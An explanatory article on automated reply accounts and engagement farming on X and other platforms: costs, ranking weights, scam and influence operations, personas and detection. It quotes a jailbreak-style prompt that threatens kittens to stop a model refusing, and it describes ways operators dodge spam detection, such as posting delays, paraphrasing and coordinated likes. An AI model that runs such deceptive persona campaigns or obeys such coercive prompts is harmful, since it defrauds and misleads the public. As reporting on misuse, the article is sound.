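# Language model agents in social media reply sections and engagement farming

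## What automated replies and engagement farming are

An automated reply is a public message that software writes and posts under someone else's social media post, with no person checking it first. Such replies appear on X (formerly Twitter), the discussion forum Reddit, the professional network LinkedIn and most other sites that allow open replies. Some come from companies answering customers, and some from hobbyists posting jokes. Others come from engagement farming, which is the pursuit of attention in order to turn it into money, sales or influence. Language models have made engagement farming much less work.

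X's *About replies and mentions* defines a reply as a response to another person's post. Reddit, LinkedIn and YouTube call this a comment. The original poster gets a notification, and people who open the post can find the reply underneath.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which, so it can continue or answer almost any text. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. On its own, a language model only produces words. A model that also takes actions is called an "agent", though Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have never agreed on a definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system finishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and its use of tools. Here, "agent" means a language model with tools (functions it can call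 to fetch or send information), so that it can read posts, decide which to answer and act over many steps.

In an automated reply account, software chooses which posts to answer, then writes and publishes the replies without a person approving each one. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the account. An AI-assisted reply is one that a model drafts or edits and a person reads and chooses to post.

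Engagement farming means posting mainly to collect views, likes, replies or followers that can become money or reach. People can do this openly. In 2012, when YouTube gave video responses a prominent place next to popular videos, people known as "reply girls" manually uploaded short, barely relevant clips of themselves as responses and collected the traffic. Published definitions are often too narrow to cover such cases. Prabhakar (2025), in *Engagement Farming*, calls engagement farming a range of deceptive practices, and the technology site EM360Tech calls it a collection of inauthentic ones.

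### Why replies suit automation

A new account with no followers may reach nobody with its own posts, but its replies appear under posts that already have readers. *How I got 560K impressions on X in 10 days*, an April 2026 post on a forum for small software businesses, calls this borrowing someone else's audience. Starting from zero followers, the author spent about 80% of the time replying to popular posts, usually within an hour of their appearance, and reported 560,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of a post on someone's screen). The author now sells this as a service, which is some reason to doubt that figure. The author also reported gaining 94 followers, or about one for every 6,000 impressions, which is easier to believe because it is less flattering.

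Replies attract views easily, but few of those views turn into followers, so the method mostly makes sense in bulk. The author estimates that the work takes 60 to 90 minutes a day, which is more than most founders of small companies will spare, but software can do it for them.

X's ranking system adds its own incentives. X explains in *Conversations Recommendations* that a post can attract more than 100,000 replies, so the system fetches a mix of recent and popular ones and scores them with a machine-learning model. Among other factors, a reply can rank higher if the original author answers it, if the reader already follows the replier, or if the replier has a Premium subscription. The operator of an unknown account can't rely on followers, but can buy the subscription and try to get the author to answer by ending every reply with a question.

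Replies are also easy to write, since the post supplies the subject and two sentences are enough, and the operator loses nothing if one is ignored. Automated accounts were already using replies to reach large audiences before language models could write well. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, analysed 14 million tweets from 2016 and 2017 that linked to articles from unreliable sources. The accounts that looked most automated tended to mention or reply to users with more followers, perhaps so that those users would pass the article on.

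### From fixed phrases to "reply guy" tools

The early reply bots needed no language model. @DBZNappa, which started on Twitter in November 2009, searched for posts containing "over 9000" and answered every one with the same line from a cartoon meme. It had tweeted well over a million times by the time Vandalog described it in *the bots are coming for your tweets* (2015). Another bot, Stealth Mountain, only told people who had written "sneak peak" that they probably meant "sneak peek".

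In *The return of Stealth Mountain*, Iaso describes rebuilding the bot in 2024 for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets any developer read its whole stream of public posts. The program scans the stream for posts that contain the misspelling and replies to them, sometimes in under 250 milliseconds. One recipient asked how the reply had arrived within a second.

Fraudsters use the same design. Akhtar, Masood and colleagues call these accounts trigger bots in *TBTrackerX*. In March 2024 they baited them with posts such as "I need help with my metamask account" (MetaMask is a cryptocurrency wallet). In their example, three accounts reply in slightly different words, each recommending a fake support address. The wording varies because identical replies would trip a filter for duplicates. A scripted bot needs a stock of paraphrases to do this, whereas a language model can write a new one every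 time. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) likewise says that older bots followed predefined scripts, while newer ones generate text that fits the context and the person.

Language models were writing social media replies before ChatGPT. In October 2020, The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* reported that an account named thegentlemetre had been using OpenAI's GPT-3 to post about once a minute on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users. *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (Cuthbertson, 2020) reported that the account did this for over a week and that some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes. The writer Philip Winston became suspicious because the account posted so often, and then thought its prose resembled GPT-3's.

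ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the technique available to people who couldn't program. For a while, some automated accounts could be identified because ChatGPT's refusals often contained the phrase "as an AI language model", and careless operators posted them along with everything else. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. These included a network of 1,140 accounts whose activity was about 36% replies. One account in the network posted an apology for being unable to browse Twitter and find the tweets it was supposed to answer.

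In April 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described a service called ReplyGuy. The customer enters a company name and web address, and the service suggests keywords. Its software then plugs the product under matching Reddit and Twitter posts, by default from the service's own pool of accounts. The name comes from internet slang for someone, usually a man, who replies to strangers' posts too often and too familiarly.

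Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, complained in February about bots that answer tweets with generic, banal commentary, often adding a question to keep the victim talking. He had just learned that people call this category of software "reply guy tools". Montti (2026) reported in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* that X spent 24 hours in July posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam.

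### From a polished sentence to an unattended agent

These tools leave very different amounts of work to the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (An "operator" here is a user who directs the agent, not the owner of a bot account.) They argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent that has to ask before every action still has little autonomy. The same model could therefore be used for every reply in the following example.

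Suppose a baker posts: "From January we're closing on Mondays. Dreading telling the regulars."

Another baker types "we did this last yr, put the sign up a month early, nobody minded in the end" and runs it through a grammar tool, which changes it to "We did this last year. Put the sign up a month early. Nobody minded in the end." The experience, the advice and the decision to answer are all the second baker's, and hardly anyone would object to this use of the tool.

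The next step is a draft generator, such as Postiz's *AI Twitter (X) Comment Generator*, where the user pastes in a post, names an angle and chooses from several replies. Someone who has never run a shop might pick "Closing one day to do the other six properly is a brave call. Your regulars will respect it." This is still an AI-assisted reply, but the opinion came from the model, and the person only picked the option they liked best.

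An agent can also find the posts to reply to. *Reply Guy*, a browser extension in the Chrome Web Store, scans the user's timeline and drafts replies in the style of the user's earlier writing. The replies follow a set mixture, for instance 40% insight, 40% casual remarks or humour and 20% "soft promotion" of the user's company. A promotional reply to the baker's post might read: "Mondays nearly broke us too. We ended up building a little rota app so everyone knew the plan." Feng and colleagues would call a user who reads each draft before it is posted an approver. They worry about rubber-stamping, where a bored user approves things without reading them. This seems likely when a founder has forty drafts to review, and replies approved this way are in practice automated, even if they are nominally AI-assisted.

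At the far end, no human checks the reply before it is published. In the June 2026 version of BlockAI's *ReplyGuyX*, the customer sets topics, a tone and a stance, and the software finds fresh posts, writes replies and publishes them through the customer's own logged-in browser. The customer can look through the history and press pause, which is close to the activity logs and off switch that Feng and colleagues give their observer. The baker might get "Fewer days, better bread. More small businesses should try this. What will you do with your Mondays?" The baker may well spend five minutes answering the question, though no human has read the baker's post when the reply appears.

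The Chrome Web Store listed three users for ReplyGuyX and seven for Reply Guy. The two extensions are evidence of what is for sale, but they don't show how many people use such tools.

The baker sees four short, friendly replies under the post and can't reliably tell from the wording which is which. If anything, the one that went through the grammar tool looks a bit too tidy.

### Machine-written, automated and deceptive

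Arguments about bots tend to conflate three questions: whether a language model wrote the text, whether software posted it without a person's approval, and whether the reply misleads people about something that matters to them, such as who is speaking, who is paying, or whether the story happened. Any combination of answers is possible for a given reply.

| A model wrote it | Software posted it alone | It misleads | Example |
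|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | a neighbour's own advice |
| no | no | yes | a paid commenter posing as a happy customer |
| no | yes | no | a labelled weather bot that puts figures into a template |
| no | yes | yes | a scripted account posing as a wallet company's help desk |
| yes | no | no | a second-language speaker's own opinion, reworded by a model |
| yes | no | yes | a generated anecdote, posted by someone it never happened to |
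| yes | yes | no | a shop's labelled assistant answering questions about opening hours |
| yes | yes | yes | an agent with an invented life story praising its operator's product |

An account that posts machine-generated text is not necessarily a bot. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts that had posted "as an AI language model", and 76 appeared to be humans sharing something ChatGPT had written.

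Automation is no proof of dishonesty either. Iaso's spelling bot introduces itself on its profile and tells people to block it if they want it to stop. In August 2026 X opened an interface through which brands can build their own automated response agents for customers, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*. Akhtar and colleagues also collected trigger bots that they class as benign, which respond to words like "logo", "graphic designer" and "essay" with offers of freelance work. (A university might want a word about the essays.)

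Deception is the hardest of the three to define, because it is unclear whether an unlabelled automated reply is deceptive if it contains nothing false. It may not be if a person stands behind it, as when a ReplyGuyX customer chooses the stance and puts their own name to it. A missing label also doesn't always fool people, and few can have believed that @DBZNappa, whose replies were about the number nine thousand, was a person. But people take a reply as a sign that someone read their post and thought it worth answering, and in these cases nobody did. This last argument seems the stronger one for ordinary conversation, especially when one operator posts many replies. Twenty unlabelled replies from one operator will mislead anyone who counts them as twenty people, even if each is accurate.

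### Two measures of a detector

Readers can't see whether a person or a program wrote a reply, so researchers and platforms use detectors, which are programs that score a text or an account for signs of automation. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts or human-run accounts that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a platform that checks a million human-written replies will wrongly flag about ten thousand of them.

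AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUC can still wrongly flag far too many human texts at the cut-off a platform chooses, because AUC measures only how well the detector ranks texts.

Short replies are especially hard to score for signs of AI writing. Yang and Menczer tested a detector that OpenAI offered in 2023, which scored text from 0 to 100, and found that the best cutoff for classifying an account as a bot was an average score of 52.7. But "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60.

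## Why replies are worth automating

Most of the money from automated replies comes indirectly. Platforms and third parties have paid some people for posting, but an operator can also use replies to build up an account, advertise a product or find people to defraud. X's payments are the best documented, but X has changed the rules so often that advice from a year ago is mostly wrong.

### What X pays for

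X began sharing revenue with its users in July 2023 (Roytburg, 2026, *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*). Early versions of the payment formula rewarded people for the arguments under their posts. Influencer Marketing Hub's *X (Twitter) Ads Revenue Sharing* describes payments that came from ads shown among the replies and depended on "verified engagements", such as likes and replies from paying subscribers. The money went to the post's author, not to the people replying, so authors had a reason to provoke replies. Two subscribers who kept answering each other could in principle both gain.

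Replies also helped an account qualify for revenue sharing. X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* lists the old requirements, which included a Premium subscription, 500 verified followers and 5 million impressions within three months. Views of replies counted towards the 5 million, according to FluxNote's *X Ad Revenue Sharing Requirements*. The software seller who grew an account mostly by replying was on course for 5.04 million impressions in 90 days, just enough to qualify on that measure. The follower requirement would have been harder to meet, because the account would have gained about 850 followers in that time, and 500 of them would have had to be paying subscribers.

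In January 2026 X moved creator payouts away from the reply section. X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) announced that payouts would depend on views by Premium subscribers in their home feed, and that X had more than doubled the payout pool. In April X started testing ways to give original authors part of the revenue, as MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts* reported. In July the head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times, for example by posting "I'll follow everyone who replies", would lose their payments. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was relying on its own AI system, Grok, to catch offenders. X removed nearly 4,000 accounts from revenue sharing that month.

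X then closed the programme on September 7, calling it "misaligned". X's *Original Content Rewards Program* sets out the rules of the replacement. X now counts one view per Premium subscriber per post, and only when at least half of the post is visible in the home feed. Applicants need 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed views from verified users in the previous 90 days, excluding views of replies. Anything "created or posted using automated means" earns nothing, though it is unclear from the rules whether that covers a post a person drafted with a chatbot.

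OpenTweet (2026), a vendor of posting software, concludes that replies now earn nothing. X's wording is a little looser. It explicitly excludes replies only from the entry requirement, so a reply might still earn something if it appears in the home feed of someone who follows its author. These earnings can't amount to much for an account with few followers, especially as Social Media Today puts Premium subscribers at fewer than 1% of X's users.

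People who provoke replies can still earn good money. Roytburg profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who spends two or three hours a day running an account called Murray Hill Guy, where he often writes deliberately annoying posts about dating. X has typically paid him $3,000 to $10,000 a month, and the betting site Polymarket once paid him $1,500 for one post. X approved the account for the new programme on the first day. An operator can aim for the same income by using automated replies to attract followers and then earning from the posts those followers see, but those posts have to pass as original and unautomated.

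### Schemes that paid people to post

For a time, other companies also paid people to post on X, through schemes the cryptocurrency industry calls "InfoFi", short for information finance. On Kaito, one of the most popular, users earned points called Yaps by posting on X about cryptocurrency, and the points converted into Kaito's own token. Unlike an ordinary advertiser, a participant in such a scheme needs only points, not customers, so someone who can produce a hundred plausible posts has an advantage over someone who writes one good one.

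On January 15, 2026, X banned apps that reward users for posting and withdrew their access to its API, which outside software uses to read and publish posts. Bier said InfoFi had produced "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to ForkLog. He expected things to improve once the bots' operators realised they were no longer being paid. Kaito's token fell from about $0.70 to $0.55, and Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, shut down Yaps.

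The ban is good evidence that payment was driving some of the spam, because X could see the accounts and the apps behind them, but it is weaker evidence of how much. After the ban, X limited replies through the API in February, and in July it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Automated replies had continued either because the operators were slow to notice that the payments had stopped or because they had other sources of income.

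### Followers, customers and victims

An operator can also make money by growing an account and selling it. X's entry requirements give a buyer a reason to pay for an account that already has followers. The buyer still has to pass an identity check to collect payouts from X, but someone who wants the account for advertising or fraud doesn't need those payouts.

Product promotion has the simplest economics, since the reply is an advertisement and the operator keeps the profit from any sale. Fraud works the same way, except that the victim gets nothing in return. If one scam reply persuades someone to hand over the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, the money stolen can pay for a great many replies that nobody answers.

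Automated replies on Reddit may be intended for AI search tools. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that companies promote their products on Reddit because these tools often scrape the site. Suppose a baker asks a forum which app is best for staff rotas, and an automated account recommends its operator's app. Months later, someone asks a chatbot the same question, and it searches the web, finds the thread and repeats the recommendation. The reply may have had only a dozen human readers, but the chatbot can recommend the app to many more people, who won't see the account that first suggested it.

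A reply can therefore succeed without likes or followers, even at the bottom of an old thread, as long as a search tool finds it. 404 Media gives no figure for how often the tactic works. Reddit deletes AI-generated posts and bans accounts that spam, so a planted recommendation may not last long enough to work.

### How ranking systems treat replies

On X, an operator who wants human readers has to rank well in two systems. One orders the replies under a post, and the other chooses posts for the main feed, called "For You".

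In July 2026 X changed the order of replies to favour people the reader already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). The change makes it harder for new accounts to reach other accounts' audiences by replying, and easier for accounts that already have a following.

The main feed works by prediction. For each reader and each post, a model estimates the chance of about sixty different actions, including a like, a reply and a click on the author's profile, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. X multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

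score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Some of the weights are negative, such as the one for a reader marking the post "not interested".

The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave replies far more weight than likes or retweets. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. Much of the advice to "reply more" seems to come from these numbers, which are now out of date. In January 2026, X released a new system built on the architecture of the Grok-1 language model, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), dates the first release with the system's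 working weights to August 13. In that version, a reply had ten times the weight of a like.

The newest release came in early December 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, lists 0.708 points for a like, 20 for a reply between mutuals (accounts that follow each other) and −55.72 for "not interested". Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of liking a mutual's post, 0.5% of replying and 0.2% of marking it "not interested". The like contributes about 0.035 points and the reply 0.1, even though the reply is ten times less likely. The chance of "not interested" subtracts about 0.11, slightly more than the reply adds.

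These weights apply to predictions about what a particular reader will do, so posting a reply doesn't add 20 points to a post's score, though people often misread the weights that way. The formula rewards posts that seem likely to start a conversation, which gives authors a reason to write bait and automated accounts plenty of it to answer.

X has started to remove that reward too. According to Mick, Grok labels posts that push people to reply, and X says predicted replies no longer count in a labelled post's favour. Mick could not confirm that this is in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. An account that replies to a stranger within seconds can also get a 30-day "fast reply spam" label, and X checks replies to large accounts for "llm slop". For You no longer shows readers replies from accounts they don't follow, only original posts.

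Publishing these details helps operators as well as researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* raised that risk about the 2023 code. An operator who learns that X penalises replies sent within seconds can program a delay. Mick also reports that a post's first like and its 32nd each give it another way to reach strangers, and an operator with 32 accounts could supply those likes. The Institute also noted that platforms change their weights frequently, which limits how long such knowledge stays useful. The penalty for "not interested", for instance, was −43.2 in August.

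### Machine-written posts and engagement on LinkedIn

Operators would have a further reason to use language models if readers responded more to what the models write. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) examined this in November using 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors. A detector called EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The researchers then compared posts by the same author, so that popular people who use AI wouldn't distort the result.

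A post with an AI score 0.1 higher than its author's other posts received 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments combined). That is about one extra reaction for the median post, which had 66. Length accounted for 59.9% of the association and having fewer links for another 34.0%. After the researchers controlled for these and eight other features, the AI score had no clear association with total engagement, but it still had a small one with comments. On this evidence, a person who wrote longer posts and left out links might do about as well without AI.

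The study is observational, so it can't show that AI caused the extra engagement. Authors may turn to a chatbot for the announcements they care about most, and those posts might have done better anyway. Authors whose AI scores rose over time gained 5.6% more engagement per post, but they may have changed other habits too. They also posted 10.7% more often, though authors whose scores fell posted 4.5% more often as well.

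The study also examined posts, not replies. It left out anything under 50 words, which would exclude most of the replies described so far, and a two-sentence reply can't gain much from being longer. Reply bots tend to end with a question, but a smaller finding was that posts ending with a question received slightly fewer comments than the same author's other posts, while posts that explicitly asked for comments received many more.

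### What a thousand replies cost

The stronger case for using a language model to write replies is that it is cheap. The example below is an account that posts 1,000 replies a month, with assumed costs chosen to be plausible for a small commercial model.

| Item | Assumption | Cost of 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reading posts and instructions | 600 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply, at $1 per million | $0.60 |
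| Writing replies | 80 tokens per reply, at $5 per million | $0.40 |
| X Premium | one month | $8.00 |
| Publishing | through the operator's own browser, with no API fee | $0.00 |
| Total | | $9.00 |

A person who took one minute per reply, at an assumed $15 an hour, would cost $250.

The income is harder to estimate, because X's rules don't include a rate per view and published estimates differ greatly. FluxNote reports $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. Pick the Platform's *X Premium* gives $2 to $12 per thousand. To recover $9, the operator needs 750,000 to 1,125,000 qualifying views at the first rate and 750 to 4,500 at the second.

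Lefkowitz's earnings fit the second estimate much better. One post drew more than 50 million views, and the next fortnightly payment was "in the thousands". At $12 per million, the post would have earned about $600 even if every view had come from a subscriber. At the second rate, it would have earned between $1,000 and $6,000 if only 1% of views had come from subscribers. However, other posts will have contributed to the same payment, and both estimates describe the programme that X has since closed.

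Revenue sharing is a poor reason to automate replies now, even at the generous rate. If each reply gets 300 views (another assumption), 1,000 replies get 300,000. At the software seller's rate of one follower per 6,000 views, that yields 50 followers at a cost of 18 cents each. The operator would need 10,000 replies to gain 500 followers, and far more to gain the 500 Premium subscribers required to earn anything from X.

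Selling something is much easier to justify. If a sale brings in $30 of profit, the operator breaks even with one sale per 3,300 replies, or roughly one per million views. A single $1,500 sponsorship like Polymarket's would cover the cost of about 166,000 replies. The actual sales rate is unknown, but it can be extremely low without the operator losing money. Suspensions add relatively little to the cost, since an operator who loses an account every month pays only for another subscription and whatever it costs to set up a new account.

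## How an automated reply account works

The $9 estimate for 1,000 replies assumes the account already exists and the software needs no supervision. Somebody has to obtain the account, decide which posts it will answer, give the model a character to play, publish the text and handle readers' responses. For a small business, one browser extension can do most of this. The published investigations mostly concern larger operations, where several people or companies divide the work.

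Nobody outside a reply operation sees all of it. Researchers see the replies but have to infer how the operator produced them. AI companies see the prompts, but they catch only operators who use their own models. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), notes that it can't follow an operation once it goes live, and says it publishes its most notable cases rather than typical ones. The reports are therefore good evidence of how these operations work, but not of how common each method is.

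### Obtaining accounts

An operator can register new accounts, buy them from a dealer or reuse old ones. Akhtar and colleagues ran a decoy account on X for 30 days in March 2024, using a system they call TBTrackerX, and drew 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. About 49% of the malicious accounts were created in January or February 2024. Another 18% were created between 2009 and 2022, and the researchers suspect that some of these had been repurposed.

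They describe four roles. "Agents" are the accounts that post the replies, though the word doesn't imply a language model here. "Followers" are accounts that follow the agents to make them look established. In the fake technical-support scams, a typical follower account had posted once and followed nearly 250 agents. "Masters" are the people who run the scam and deal with the victims, and "farms" are marketplaces that sell and manage accounts.

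The researchers could observe the agents and followers on X, but they had to infer the masters and farms. They counted each distinct contact address as one master, which gave 356 masters for the fake-support scams. At least ten agents promoted each of the 20 busiest addresses, which is good evidence of coordination. But one person can own several email addresses, so there may have been far fewer than 356 people. The evidence for farms is weaker. It comes partly from the resemblance between accounts used in different scams, which suggests that their masters bought them from the same dealers.

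More recent operations have built up large stocks of accounts. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Most of the accounts were created in June and July 2025. In another case, a platform aimed at Malaysian voters managed about 1,000 X accounts. Its software gave each account a "warm-up" period of ordinary-looking activity before the campaign used it. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul, which sold access to it.

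TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported in August 2026 that X had identified about 200,000 accounts, of which only 200 had posted against AI data centres. An operator with that many accounts can lose a few hundred without much trouble.

### Choosing posts to answer

The simplest way for an automated account to choose posts to answer is to search for a word. Akhtar and colleagues began with 30 words that earlier research and news reports had linked to reply bots. They found that 19 still attracted replies and kept ten of those, since some of the others overlapped.

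| Trigger words | What the replies offered |
|---|---|
| metamask, trustwallet, hacked | fake technical support |
| IPTV, shrooms | pirated television and illegal drugs |
| cashapp, sugar daddy | gifts of money, as bait for extortion |
| logo, graphic designer, essay | freelance work, which the researchers class as benign |

Twice a day, the decoy posted a plea for help containing one of the words and a long number that made each post unique. Over the month, "metamask" drew 1,011 replies and "cashapp" drew 76. The accounts responded to the word regardless of how odd the post was, although one of the freelancers asked what the number meant.

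Matching keywords takes little computation but is crude. A person who warns others about MetaMask scams may get the same replies as a person who needs help with MetaMask, because both posts contain the trigger word. A language model can read the post first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation that OpenAI named High Five and linked to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operator gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked it to suggest themes for replies, then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, most of them praising President Marcos or attacking Vice-President Duterte.

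Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) disclosed a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. For each post an account came across, Claude decided whether that persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, depending on the client's political aims. Anthropic considered this the most novel part of the operation, because the model chose which posts to engage with as well as writing the text.

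Some operators choose which posts to reply to based on who wrote them, with little regard for the topic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud network that looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. Another operation in the report, Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. After *Rolling Stone Argentina* published an unflattering article about him, the operation's accounts complained about it in replies to the magazine's posts about music, including one about a singer on the cover.

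### Giving the model a persona and a post

For each reply, the operator's program sends the model a block of text called a prompt. Part of the prompt stays the same every time and describes the persona, the aim and any limits on length or subject. The program adds the post the model has to answer.

Suppose the seller of the rota app from the earlier example wants to automate its reply to the baker. Before the baker posts anything, the operator writes the fixed part of the prompt. It might describe an invented café owner of eight years, with a history of problems at the café, who writes short, friendly messages and mentions the app whenever staffing comes up. The program later pastes the baker's announcement underneath, and the model returns a sentence about how Mondays nearly broke the café too.

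Operators don't normally publish their prompts, but one network posted pieces of its own by accident. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 X accounts that had been trying to influence American elections that year. The accounts had produced more than 130,000 posts since January, and every one was a reply. Most of the political replies supported Donald Trump and other Republican candidates, though the network also took sides in two Republican primaries. (Both of its candidates lost.)

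People seem to have designed at least some of the personas, since many of the profile banners matched the profile pictures in theme or colour. The accounts had European-sounding first and last names, and a minority had biographies such as "Girl Mom :)" and "Christ is King!"

The model sometimes added a note explaining how it had followed its instructions, and the software published the note with the reply. One reply about baseball ended with a note that it "does not mention gambling or exceed the character limit". A reply about a murder case included a note that it had avoided mentioning Israel, as instructed. Another began with "Unbiased tweet" and then praised Trump's economic record.

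The sports replies had no political content. Linvill and Warren think they were meant to make the accounts look like they belonged to ordinary people with other interests. A reader who checked an account's history would find opinions about both hockey and Kamala Harris.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They used some of these personas to urge a former Chinese police officer, now in America, to talk about the failures of American policy.

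### Generating the reply

Automated replies don't have to come from a language model, and it is hard to tell how many of the TBTrackerX replies did. In the fake-support scams, 51% of the replies put a contact address in brackets, which suggests that a program was filling in a template. Older software can vary the wording by swapping in synonyms, so varied wording doesn't prove that a language model wrote the replies.

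Akhtar and colleagues used two versions of an OpenAI detector to try to determine whether the accounts posted AI text. The detectors flagged 72% and 84% of the fake-support accounts as likely users of AI text, but they also flagged 71% and 77% of the freelance accounts, many of which the researchers believe belonged to real people advertising their own work. The detectors predate ChatGPT and the replies are very short, so this is poor evidence either way. The experiment shows how reply operations chose targets and organised accounts in 2024, but not how many of them used language models then, let alone now.

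The evidence from *Digital Yard Signs* is much better, because the replies revealed that a language model wrote them. In May 2024, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by calling itself "an AI language model trained by OpenAI" and offering to help with any questions. Similar slips had exposed fox8, the botnet that Yang and Menczer found in 2023.

In June 2024 the network switched to Dolphin, an open model that its creator, Eric Hartford, had tuned to refuse as little as possible. Linvill and Warren could tell because Dolphin often signed its replies. The operator had apparently copied instructions Hartford had published, which tell the model that it and its mother will get a $2,000 tip each time it obeys and that a kitten will be killed each time it refuses. In one post, the model declined to write a tweet, then wrote that its answer "would save kittens and comply with the user's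 request".

This switch matters because OpenAI can ban a customer, but nobody can withdraw a model that an operator has already downloaded. The switch led to some embarrassing posts, but the network's output still rose sharply in the same month.

Other operations used a chatbot to write posts in bulk and don't seem to have connected it to their accounts. A Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned in 2026 supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags and asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time. Some batches came with a button for copying all the tweets, which suggests that a person pasted them somewhere else. The operator used the same method to advertise shops.

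OpenAI found something similar in Sneer Review, an operation that probably originated in China. The operation's staff had asked ChatGPT to write their performance review, which described logging into each account to check that it was active. Language models wrote the comments for these fake people, but a human may have posted each one.

### Posting it

Automated posting often has obvious timing patterns. More than 75% of the accounts in TBTrackerX's fake-giveaway campaigns had sent at least five replies in a row no more than 15 seconds apart. Most of the fake-support accounts were slower, and over 80% of them left gaps of five minutes or longer. Akhtar and colleagues think that the slower accounts were trying to look human, and that the rapid replies help explain why X suspended so many of the fast ones.

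The suspension figures don't really support this. By the end of December 2024, X had suspended 65% of the giveaway accounts and 67% of the slower fake-support accounts. It had also suspended 57% of the accounts selling drugs and pirated television, and 13% of the freelancers' accounts. X may have been reacting to something other than speed, such as user reports or the email addresses in the replies.

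Another 640 malicious accounts were still active on X in December. The researchers counted an account as active if X hadn't suspended it and its owner hadn't deleted or renamed it, so the total includes many that had posted nothing since August. Suspension can also come too late to matter. Earlier studies found that malicious accounts typically lasted two to six months, and at the five-minute pace, an account could send thousands of replies in that time.

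Large operations set targets for their accounts and track the results. In Trolling Stone, OpenAI found instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and a daily progress report. The Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked each politician's likes and views, and a setting for how many artificial views each politician should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views for the prime minister's account.

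Accounts can also reply to each other. In Sneer Review, a main account typically posted a comment and several others answered it, so that other users would find a discussion already under way. For one video smearing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments. TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, so the operation had probably written most of them.

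### Passing readers on

A scam reply has to move the victim to a place where someone can take the money. In TBTrackerX, the fake-support accounts mostly gave an email address, the sellers of drugs and pirated television named another social media account, and the giveaway accounts asked for a direct message. The freelancers tended to link to a portfolio. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar fake-support scams had stolen at least 38.4 bitcoin.

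OpenAI divides the process into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. The golf replies to doctors were pings. A Cambodian romance scam called Date Bait combined software with staff. Its pings were advertisements that led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT to translate their messages and pressed the men for larger and larger payments.

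The scammers automated the part where most people lose interest and used staff to talk to the few who stayed interested. According to their own records, they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

Political replies often don't direct readers to another page or account. Linvill and Warren compare the output of the network they studied to political yard signs, because it seemed to exist mainly to be seen in passing. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes replies that usually asked real Substack users to follow the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. OpenAI checked 36 articles by the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

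In influence-for-hire, the money comes from the client. High Five's operator also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical reports about the campaign, probably for its current client and future ones. An agency that can show a client several thousand favourable comments may get paid even if no voter reads them. This would help explain why such operations continue even though investigators keep finding very low engagement.

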